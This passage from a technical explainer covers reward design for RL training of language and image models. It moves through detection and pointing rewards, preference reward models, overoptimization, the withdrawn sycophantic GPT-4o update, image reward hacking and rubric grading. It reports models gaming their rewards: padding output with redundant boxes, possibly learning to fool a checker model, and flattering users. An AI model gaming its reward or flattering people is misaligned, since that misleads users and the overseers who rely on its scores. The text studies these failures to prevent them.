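- **Clipping.** If GRPO clips changes in probability at 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. Random training could therefore strengthen existing habits, and Qwen's habit of reasoning in code happens to help with mathematics.
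- **Contamination.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory, and Llama 3.1 only 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **Model strength.** Others argue that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains and that strong models outside the Qwen family improve as well.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which makes the case for contamination, also reports that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowers the base model's accuracy. A test that uses the template therefore understates how good the model was to begin with, and some of the apparent learning may just be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes contamination because its training datasets don't appear among the sources listed for the Qwen model, but this doesn't explain how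 the model could complete benchmark problems from memory.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave an OLMo-2 model strings of random tokens instead of problems, again with random rewards. The outcome depended strongly on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. According to the paper, this is because a prompt can bring out behaviour the model is already capable of, and random updates sometimes reinforce that behaviour.

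Anyone who claims that a reward works should therefore compare it with a random one, preferably on several model families and on problems newer than the models. All the vision experiments below use Qwen models. Nobody has shown that random rewards would produce the same gains in these experiments, but comparing two rewards on the same model is more convincing than comparing a trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning.

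### Finding one object

Many image collections already have annotations that a program can use as the known answer. For boxes, the standard measure is IoU, the shared area divided by the total area covered. Suppose the annotated box is 10 units wide and 10 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 2 units too far to the right. They share 8 × 10 = 80 square units and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so

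IoU = 80 / 120 ≈ 0.67

If the model's box is also 2 units too low, the IoU drops to 64/136, or 0.47. Many benchmarks would count that as a miss, because they require at least 0.5. Boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0 however far apart they are, so the reward can't guide the model toward the correct box until the two overlap.

*VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used IoU plus a format reward to train a 3-billion-parameter model to find the one object that a phrase describes. The training phrases mentioned only location or appearance. On a harder test, with tasks such as working out which player is the goalkeeper, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples instead lowered accuracy to 54.8%.

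### Finding several objects

When an image contains several objects, the designer has to decide how to treat missing and extra boxes. Liu, Sun and colleagues' *Visual-RFT* (2025) uses the average IoU of the boxes the model draws, plus terms for confidence and format. Boxes with an IoU below 0.5 count as 0. *Visual-RFT++* keeps this reward.

A reward that averages IoU over only the boxes a model draws does not penalize missed objects. If an image has two annotated objects, a model that draws one box with an IoU of 0.9 gets 0.9, while a model that finds both objects with an IoU of 0.8 each gets 0.8.

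The confidence term gives a reward of c, the model's stated confidence, for a box that matches an object and 1 − c for one that doesn't. If a box has a 70% chance of matching, the expected reward is 0.7c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.4c, which is highest at c = 1. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence of 1 for any box that is more likely to match than not.

The reward still worked well in practice. With eight training images for each of eight categories, it raised a 2-billion-parameter model's detection score from 19.6 to 47.4, while fine-tuning on the same images raised it to 30.2. The flaw may have done little harm because the prompts name one category at a time and many photographs contain only one bed or one toilet.

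That detection score is mean average precision (mAP). For each category, average precision combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of objects the model found. The common version averages this over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, then over categories.

Shen and colleagues first tried mAP itself as the reward, and the model learned to draw redundant boxes. Their prompts asked for several kinds of objects, some of which weren't in the image. The standard scoring software ignores any category with no annotated object in that image, so boxes for absent objects cost nothing. The model learned to name everything on the list, and its outputs grew longer and longer. They then multiplied the reward by

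min(1, number of annotated objects / number of predicted boxes)

On a filtered version of the COCO test images, which covers all 80 categories, the model scored 14.2 before training. Training on plain mAP lowered the score to 11.8, while training with the factor added raised it to 21.1. Because plain mAP made the model worse, it is unlikely that any reward would have produced the gain. The model also began to identify which objects were present before drawing boxes, and it may have become more cautious. In a 32-billion-parameter version, the share of boxes that were correct rose from 57% to 74%, but the share of objects found rose only from 47.6% to 48.7%.

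Park and colleagues use a simpler formula in TARS. They pair each predicted box with at most one annotated object with the same label, add up the IoUs of the pairs, and divide by the number of predicted boxes or annotated objects, whichever is larger. Here are the four rewards for the image with two objects, without the terms for confidence and format:

| Model's output | Average over predicted boxes | Plain mAP | mAP with the count factor | Divided by the larger count |
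| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box at 0.9 | **0.90** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Two boxes at 0.8 | 0.80 | **0.70** | **0.70** | **0.80** |
| Two boxes at 0.8 and two for absent objects | 0.40 | **0.70** | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The complete output without extra boxes gets the highest score only in the last two columns. Dividing by the larger count also rewards small improvements, while mAP changes only when a box crosses one of the ten thresholds.

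A reward that scores each image well can still produce a model that neglects rare categories. Park and colleagues worked with animals and crop pests, some of which appear in very few training images and so have little influence on training. They multiplied the advantages for each image by a weight that grows with the rarity of the species and the model's error rate on it. Multiplying the rewards instead would have no effect, because GRPO cancels any constant that multiplies all the rewards for one image. The weighting improved recognition of rare species over ordinary GRPO on all four of their benchmarks.

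### Pointing at objects

A robot or a program that clicks on a screen may need only a point. Any point on a cup is a correct answer to "point to the cup", so comparing the output with one annotated point would penalize good answers. Su and colleagues give full credit anywhere inside the annotated region. Outside it, the credit is

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance to the region in pixels and σ is usually 40. A point 80 pixels away gets 0.14, so the model can learn from a miss, which IoU doesn't allow when boxes don't overlap. A point 20 pixels away would get 0.88, but a cap of 0.70 or less, depending on how precise the annotation is, keeps near misses well below hits.

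When there are several objects, the program pairs points with objects one to one. Half of the reward comes from the average credit per point and per object. The other half multiplies the credit per object by penalties for a wrong count and for points within 5 pixels of each other. With two objects, one perfect point earns about 0.43, while two near misses at 0.70 each earn 0.70. (Further safeguards can lower these numbers.)

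Some instructions include a starting point, such as "point to the face of the person that the current point is on". A model could earn some reward by copying that point, so Su and colleagues cap the reward at 0.25 if the answer stays near it and misses the target.

One study trained a 4-billion-parameter model with different parts of a reward and tested it on 982 pointing questions. A single-object answer had to fall inside the target, and for several objects the count also had to be right.

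| Reward | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 56.1% |
| Distance only | 60.2% |
| Distance and coverage of all objects | 62.4% |
| Limit on copying | 61.4% |
| Limit on copying, plus a bonus for moving toward the target | 60.0% |
| Full reward | 65.6% |

Each result comes from a single trained model, so differences of one or two points may be chance. The full reward's lead over distance alone is more convincing. The bonus for moving closer seems to have hurt on questions with a starting point, where it should have helped most. Accuracy on those questions fell from 49.5% to 41.0%.

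### When the answer is right but the model misread the image

A reward that checks only the final answer can reinforce false reasoning. If a question asks whether a blue truck is to the left or right of a white car, a model that detects neither vehicle will still guess correctly half the time. When the guess is correct, GRPO reinforces every token of the response, including an invented description of where the truck is.

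Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, address this with a second model called Perceval. It compares each claim about the image with the image itself and returns the exact words of any claim it considers wrong. A program finds those words in the answer and lowers the advantage of their tokens:

new advantage = A − α × |A|

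All other tokens keep the advantage A. With α = 0.1, a misreading in the only correct answer of a group of four gets +1.56 instead of +1.73, and one in a wrong answer gets −0.64 instead of −0.58. A misreading that leads to a correct answer is therefore still reinforced, only slightly less than the other tokens in that answer.

A larger penalty didn't work better. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter model on V*, a test with 191 questions about small objects in large images:

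| Training | Accuracy on V* |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60.7% |
| GRPO, final answer only | 80.1% |
| With Perceval, α = 0.03 | 81.7% |
| With Perceval, α = 0.1 | 83.3% |
| With Perceval, α = 0.3 | 78.5% |

Min and colleagues suggest that a large α penalizes the harmless words inside a flagged claim too heavily. With the best setting, the model answered six more questions correctly than with GRPO alone, so V* by itself is weak evidence. A 7-billion-parameter model gained a similar amount, from 84.3% to 86.4%. Scores on most of the other benchmarks rose too. On one mathematics test, the smaller model improved from 23.4% to 26.3%, although Perceval was not used in the mathematics training. In the truck example, the model trained with GRPO alone answered "left" without first locating the vehicles. The model trained with Perceval found the white car near a building with a red roof and correctly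 answered "right".

Perceval is a trained model rather than a fixed rule. It learned from error labels written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, so it can be wrong and a policy could learn to fool it. Min and colleagues argue that the policy didn't learn to do so, because the share of answers with flagged errors fell at first and then levelled off instead of continuing toward zero. But a policy that had learned to hide some of its errors could produce the same curve. The gains on tests that Perceval doesn't score are better evidence that the policy reads images more accurately.

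## Rewards learned from human comparisons of texts and images

Perceval learned from labels that marked each false claim about an image. Nobody can mark the exact words that make a reply cold or the part of a picture that makes it dull, but most people can say which of two replies or pictures they prefer. A reward model turns many such choices into a score for any single output. Developers build and use one in three steps:

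1. A model produces two outputs for the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers repeat this for thousands of prompts.
2. They take a pretrained network, replace its usual output with a single number, and train it until the numbers fit people's choices.
3. During reinforcement learning, the network scores each rollout, and PPO or GRPO uses the score as the reward.

### From choices to scores

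The standard way to fit the scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two outputs, then

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

| Score gap in favour of A | Predicted preference for A |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

For each pair, training minimises −log of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. If the two scores differ by 1, this loss is 0.31 when the person chose the higher-scoring output and 1.31 when they chose the other, so an unlikely choice changes the network more than a likely one.

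The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison does not record why someone chose one option over the other. If they prefer a reply that is longer, warmer and more accurate, the network has to learn from other pairs which of these differences mattered.

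Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In the formula, the gap between two answers' rewards is estimated only from how consistently people choose the same one. Suppose 95 of 100 raters prefer a medical answer without a typo to the same answer with one. The estimated gap is then 2.94. If only 60 of 100 prefer the correct dose to a wrong one, because most of them don't notice the mistake, the gap is 0.41. A reward model that fits these choices would penalise the typo about seven times as heavily as the wrong dose.

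The third loss comes from disagreement between labellers. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, its labellers agreed about 73% of the time. The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single shared ranking. Even if it were exactly right, two people comparing the same outputs would agree only 61% of the time when the scores differed by 1, and 79% when they differed by 2. But lasting differences in taste can also cause disagreement. If 60% of users like jokes in their answers and 40% hate them, the fitted score is higher for answers with jokes, and a policy trained on it may joke with everyone.

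### Length bias

Longer answers are often more thorough, so raters may choose them more often. If the longer answer wins 60% of the comparisons, a reward model that detects only length would still predict raters' choices better than chance by scoring the longer answer 0.41 higher. Training could then raise the reward by adding words, even ones that no rater would want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same weakness in methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. Smaller models and models kept closer to the reference model relied more on simple features such as length. A length correction changed how much quality the policy gained for a given amount of drift from the reference model, but quality still fell when training went too far, and the correction may have made this worse. Length is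 therefore probably only one of several features that these methods exploit.

### Over-optimization

To measure how far a policy can safely be optimised against a learned score, researchers need to know the true reward at every stage, and asking people each time would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its choices as the truth and used them to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked its "gold" score from the 6-billion-parameter model.

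The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. The other way was PPO. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

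Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they turn into losses. (This β is not the KL coefficient.) For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve is easy to calculate. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

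Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise each follow a bell curve with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average in true reward, so a higher score still predicts a better answer. For the true reward to fall, the proxy must be wrong in some other way, for instance by giving high scores to unusual answers that were absent from its training data.

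Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same data four times didn't help. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization against the proxy than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

At any given KL divergence, policies trained with the KL penalty had about the same gold score as policies trained without it, so the penalty gave no more protection than stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The policies were also from the GPT-3 family, and the gold model itself misjudges some outputs, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current systems with human raters.

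Later work shows the same overall pattern. The 2024 study of direct methods found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits those methods' results, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the greatest possible improvement over the initial policy is

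σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a policy has no information about the rest. The best of N random draws from a bell curve improves only very slowly as N grows.

Suppose p is one in a thousand. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 6.4, so the limit is 3.6 standard deviations, and a KL divergence above 6.4 can't raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.2, so more data supports more optimisation, but with steeply diminishing returns.

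In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The gold standard was again a model, so its errors may differ from people's.

### Why a low test error isn't enough

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons held out from its training. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a reward model can do well on most comparisons and still produce a bad policy. In its example, option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons of option 1 with option 2, but only one of option 1 with option 3.

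The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between options 1 and 2. Option 3 is worse than option 1 but has a 27% chance of winning their single comparison. If it wins, the best fit to the data puts option 3 infinitely far above option 1, because any finite gap would leave some chance of the opposite result. The policy then always chooses option 3. In a test set with the same proportions, the reward model would put only about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order.

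Zhu and colleagues propose updating the labels as well as the model after each pass through the data. A label that starts as "option 3 won" gradually moves toward the model's predicted probability. Pairs compared many times still determine their scores, while a pair compared only once has little influence.

Fluri and colleagues proved a more general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). A sufficiently low average error guarantees a good policy, but for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model with that error leads to a bad policy. This happens because training changes which outputs the policy produces, so the test data no longer represent them.

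A policy trained with a KL penalty can still exploit errors in the reward model. Suppose 99% of the initial model's answers have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% have a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores them at 5. The average error is only 0.06. With a KL coefficient of 1, the policy that maximizes the penalized score multiplies the probability of the bad answers by e⁵ before rescaling, which raises them from 1% of the output to 60%.

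### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release. The update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reward signals used to train the update.

OpenAI trains with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

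Adding reward signals together can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but if the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave each signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs data.

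The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

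The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and agreed to let behavioural problems block a release, even when user test results are good. More ratings of the same kind might not have helped, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A test for one problem doesn't detect others, and a later reward used to train ChatGPT gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins.

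### Reward models for images

Most reward models for images build on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors, with similar vectors for an image and a text that match. CLIP alone can score how well a picture fits a prompt, but nobody trained it on people's preferences between pictures. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, describe three common scores that add human judgments:

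- **HPS** (Human Preference Score) comes from training CLIP further on people's choices between images.
- **PickScore** uses the same approach with a different collection of choices, Pick-a-Pic.
- **Aesthetic Score** uses a small network that predicts from CLIP's image vector how attractive people would find the picture. It ignores the prompt, so a beautiful picture of a dog can score well when the prompt asks for a cat.

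In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared such scores on four sets of human choices. The table shows how often each score was higher for the image that people preferred. DiT-Reward is their own model, and HPSv2 and HPSv3 are later versions of HPS.

| Reward | ImageReward data | PickScore data | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
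| Aesthetic Score | 57.4% | 56.8% | 76.8% | 59.9% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | **70.5%** | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 65.1% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| DiT-Reward | **67.0%** | 66.7% | **85.6%** | **77.6%** |

Random guessing would score 50%. PickScore leads on its own data, but newer models beat it on other datasets. Part of each model's accuracy may therefore come from learning the tastes of a particular group of raters. These figures also don't show how close the models are to the best possible accuracy, which depends on how often the raters agreed.

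In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that weak rewards are easier to hack. In their tests, CLIP predicted 60% of human choices, HPS 73%, and two newer rewards, ICT and HP, about 88%. ICT and one of the two test sets came from the same research group. When they trained an image generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps, its CLIP score rose by 7.3%, but its HPS score fell by 2.8% and its HP score by 4.4%.

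### What the rewards do to pictures

Many of the generators in these experiments follow a fixed path from random noise to a picture, which limits the variety of rollouts that GRPO can compare. Flow-GRPO solves this by adding randomness during generation. Liu, He and Li (2026) report in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* that more than 200 papers have followed Flow-GRPO since mid-2025. Every generation step gets equal credit, as every token does in a text, even though early steps set the layout and later ones refine the details.

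Hong and colleagues used a different type of generator, Janus-Pro, to see what the model learns from each reward. They trained it with HPS, with the object detector Grounding DINO, with a vision-language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt (ORM), and with HPS and the detector combined.

HPS led to oversaturated colours and pictures that matched their prompts less well. After about 1,200 steps, the scores began to collapse. The detector and ORM led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the centre, but the pictures scored lower for beauty. The combined reward was more stable, though its pictures were still too colourful.

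With all four rewards, the images also had structural errors, including warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. An object detector can recognize a racket even if its shape is physically impossible.

To measure this blind spot, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that has visible errors and one that doesn't. Eight existing rewards scored between 0.39 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and a tie counts as half. Aesthetic Score got 0.42, so it gave the flawed picture the higher score more often than not. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs.

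Their remedy, ArtifactReward, asks a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is

probability of "no" / (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

A program improved the wording of the question by testing variants on about 200 pictures labelled for artifacts. The final wording mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic effects. ArtifactReward scored 0.80 on the pairs but still put 39 in the wrong order. The other rewards were not tuned this way.

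The researchers then added ArtifactReward to each of the training rewards. These are scores from GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the version of Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters:

| Training reward | Fits the prompt | Realism | Beauty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
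| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

HPS alone made the pictures prettier but less realistic. ArtifactReward more than reversed the loss of realism but removed most of the gain in beauty. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop in beauty to less exaggerated colour. With the smaller, 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, HPS raised all three scores, including realism. The harm to realism is therefore harder to see in a weak generator, which almost any training may improve.

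### Reference images as a moving target

A fixed reward model keeps the same errors while the policy learns to exploit them. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore update the reward model during training. Their method, Adv-GRPO, compares the average PickScore of generated pictures with that of a set of good reference pictures. When the generated pictures score higher, they treat this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain part of the reward model to distinguish the two groups, with the references as the good examples.

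The resulting generator had almost the same PickScore as one trained with ordinary Flow-GRPO (22.78 against 22.82, up from 21.70 before training), but human evaluators preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons.

The contrast was stronger for pictures containing written words. The reward here comes from a program that reads the text in the picture, and both methods raised the accuracy it measured from 0.58 to 0.91. Despite the equal accuracy, people preferred the look of the Adv-GRPO pictures 85.3% of the time.

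The text-reading program is a fixed rule, so Adv-GRPO can't retrain it. For this task, Adv-GRPO instead adds a second reward for similarity to a reference picture, measured by CLIP. The result therefore supports using reference pictures but doesn't test the adversarial part of the method.

The reference pictures came from another generator, Qwen-Image, and copying them probably explains much of the model's improvement in style. Copying alone doesn't explain the improvement in accuracy, because text accuracy reached only 0.68 when Mao and colleagues fine-tuned the model directly on reference pictures.

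### A generator as the reward model

Yang and colleagues built the reward model DiT-Reward from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, because a network that can generate realistic pictures must contain information about how objects fit together. DiT-Reward adds a tiny amount of noise to a picture, runs it through the generator's layers together with the prompt, and converts the internal activations into a score. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry formula on the same mix of human choices as HPSv3.

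DiT-Reward predicted human choices only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points more accurately than HPSv3, but the difference was clearer in reinforcement learning. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated pictures from both training runs every 60 steps. GPT-5's ratings averaged 7.41 out of 10 for the policy trained with DiT-Reward and 7.18 for the one trained with HPSv3. The untrained generator scored 7.29, so training with HPSv3 slightly lowered GPT-5's average rating. Gemini's ratings averaged 7.02 and 6.61, both above the untrained generator's 6.53.

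DiT-Reward didn't prevent reward hacking. Its score kept rising after the outside ratings had peaked, and by about step 1,020 both runs had visible problems, such as stiff faces that all looked straight at the viewer. Training with HPSv3 tended to exaggerate colour and contrast, while training with DiT-Reward led to duller colours, unrequested faces and a weaker match with the prompt. Since both reward models learned from the same human choices, these differences must come from their underlying networks or how they process images.

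### A penalty only for suspicious pictures

The KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, including good ones. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies it only to pictures whose reward looks suspicious, about 10% of each batch. It checks each picture with Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, another model of human preferences. Suppose the training reward ranks a picture above 95% of its batch, but the other two rank it above only 20% and 30%. Their average is 25%, which is 70 points below the training reward's ranking, so the picture's high reward probably reflects reward hacking.

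GARDO also replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy from time to time, and increases the advantage of good pictures that differ from the rest of their group. These are the results of 600 steps of training on text accuracy:

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
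| GRPO with a KL penalty on every picture | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO got nearly all of the gain in accuracy without lowering HPSv3, which wasn't used in training. When the reward checked the number, colour and position of objects, GARDO matched unpenalised GRPO's score of 0.95, but HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 9.27. With the ordinary KL penalty, HPSv3 rose to 10.17, but the score on the training task reached only 0.81.

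GARDO depends on two checkers, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, which both miss some errors. In Hong and colleagues' test, Aesthetic Score did worse than chance at spotting structural errors, and ImageReward was right only about two-thirds of the time. If the training reward and both checkers overrate an image of a warped racket, GARDO won't penalise it.

He and colleagues also tried dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which needs no extra model. Text accuracy was still 0.92, and HPSv3 rose from 8.11 to 8.32, still far below its original score.

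### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Main drawback found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty on every picture | A reference model | Slower progress on the training reward |
| GARDO | Two more reward models | Misses errors that all the reward models share |
| ArtifactReward | About 200 labelled pictures and a judge model | Less attractive pictures |
| Adv-GRPO | Reference pictures, and retraining if the reward is a learned model | With PickScore, image quality still fell below the original generator's |
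| DiT-Reward | Human choices and a large generator to convert | Hacking still appeared, and pictures matched prompts less well |
| Separate targets for each prompt | Several rewards and many sample pictures per prompt | Few pictures improved on every reward |

The last row describes Ba and colleagues' method. Pictures for some prompts can't score as high as those for others, so a single target encourages the generator to raise its scores on the hard prompts without making better pictures. Their method generates sample pictures for each prompt, keeps those that no other sample beats on all rewards at once, and uses their scores as the target. GPT-4o checks for early signs of collapse, removes the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. People preferred the results in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 17% of the pictures improved on all four rewards.

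DiT-Reward can run faster than HPSv3, the model it replaces, if the policy uses the same internal image format. The reward model can then score a picture without first converting it to pixels. Scoring takes 54 milliseconds per picture, compared with 89 for HPSv3, and uses about the same memory. With ordinary pixels, DiT-Reward takes 154 milliseconds and 70% more memory.

These studies used different generators and judges, so their results don't rank the remedies. Mao and colleagues did compare three of them on the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3:

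| Training | PickScore | Text accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| PickScore and text accuracy combined | 21.60 | 0.91 |
| Adv-GRPO | 22.78 | 0.91 |

Adv-GRPO's two results come from separate training runs, one for each reward, while the combined method had to improve both at once. That makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the combined method, whose PickScore ended up slightly below the untrained generator's 21.70. The KL result also depends on the size of the penalty. The generator learns little if the penalty is too large, and reward hacking returns if it is too small.

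## Rubrics graded by a language model

A reward model gives each answer a single number, so nobody can tell from the score whether it reflects accuracy or length. With a rubric, the designer lists what a good answer to a particular prompt needs, a language model called the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a reward. If a score looks wrong, the designer can find the criterion responsible.

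Grading can still go wrong in two ways. The judge can misread a criterion and give an answer credit it hasn't earned, which a better judge would do less often. The rubric can also omit something important, in which case even a perfect judge can give a bad answer full marks.

### From criteria to a reward

The best-known set of rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models on medical conversations. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians across 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, an average of nearly ten each.

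Few developers can afford to have people write criteria for every prompt in a training set, so many have language models write them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes these prompt-specific rubrics from earlier methods like Constitutional AI (2022), which applies one fixed list of principles to every prompt.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had two OpenAI models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. The models could see a reference answer while writing. They labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The reward for an answer is then

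reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The pitfalls have positive wording, such as "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

One of the medical questions concerns a man weighing 65 kg with far too much acid in his blood. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too quickly is dangerous. The original rubric has seven criteria with numerical weights. Here are three of them, with three possible answers:

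| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the formula correctly | 5 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 4 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 5/14 = 0.36 | 9/14 = 0.64 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

Answer A recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B does the calculation and advises caution but never states a dose, while answer C gives the safe dose and the reason for it without the calculation. B and C get the same reward, although only C answers the question.

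Suppose the judge accepts B's "give only part of it at first" as close enough to the recommended dose. B then gets full marks because the judge misapplied a criterion. Now suppose that C also makes a false claim about a drug interaction. C loses no marks for it, even though the judge applied all three criteria correctly, because the rubric has no criterion that covers such claims.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried what they call implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose numerical weights. This worked slightly better than adding up separate marks, but it is less transparent.

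### Evidence that rubrics help

Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters using GRPO and 16 answers per prompt. In one experiment they used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and another 1,000 for testing:

| Training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
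| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote with reference answers | 35.9% |

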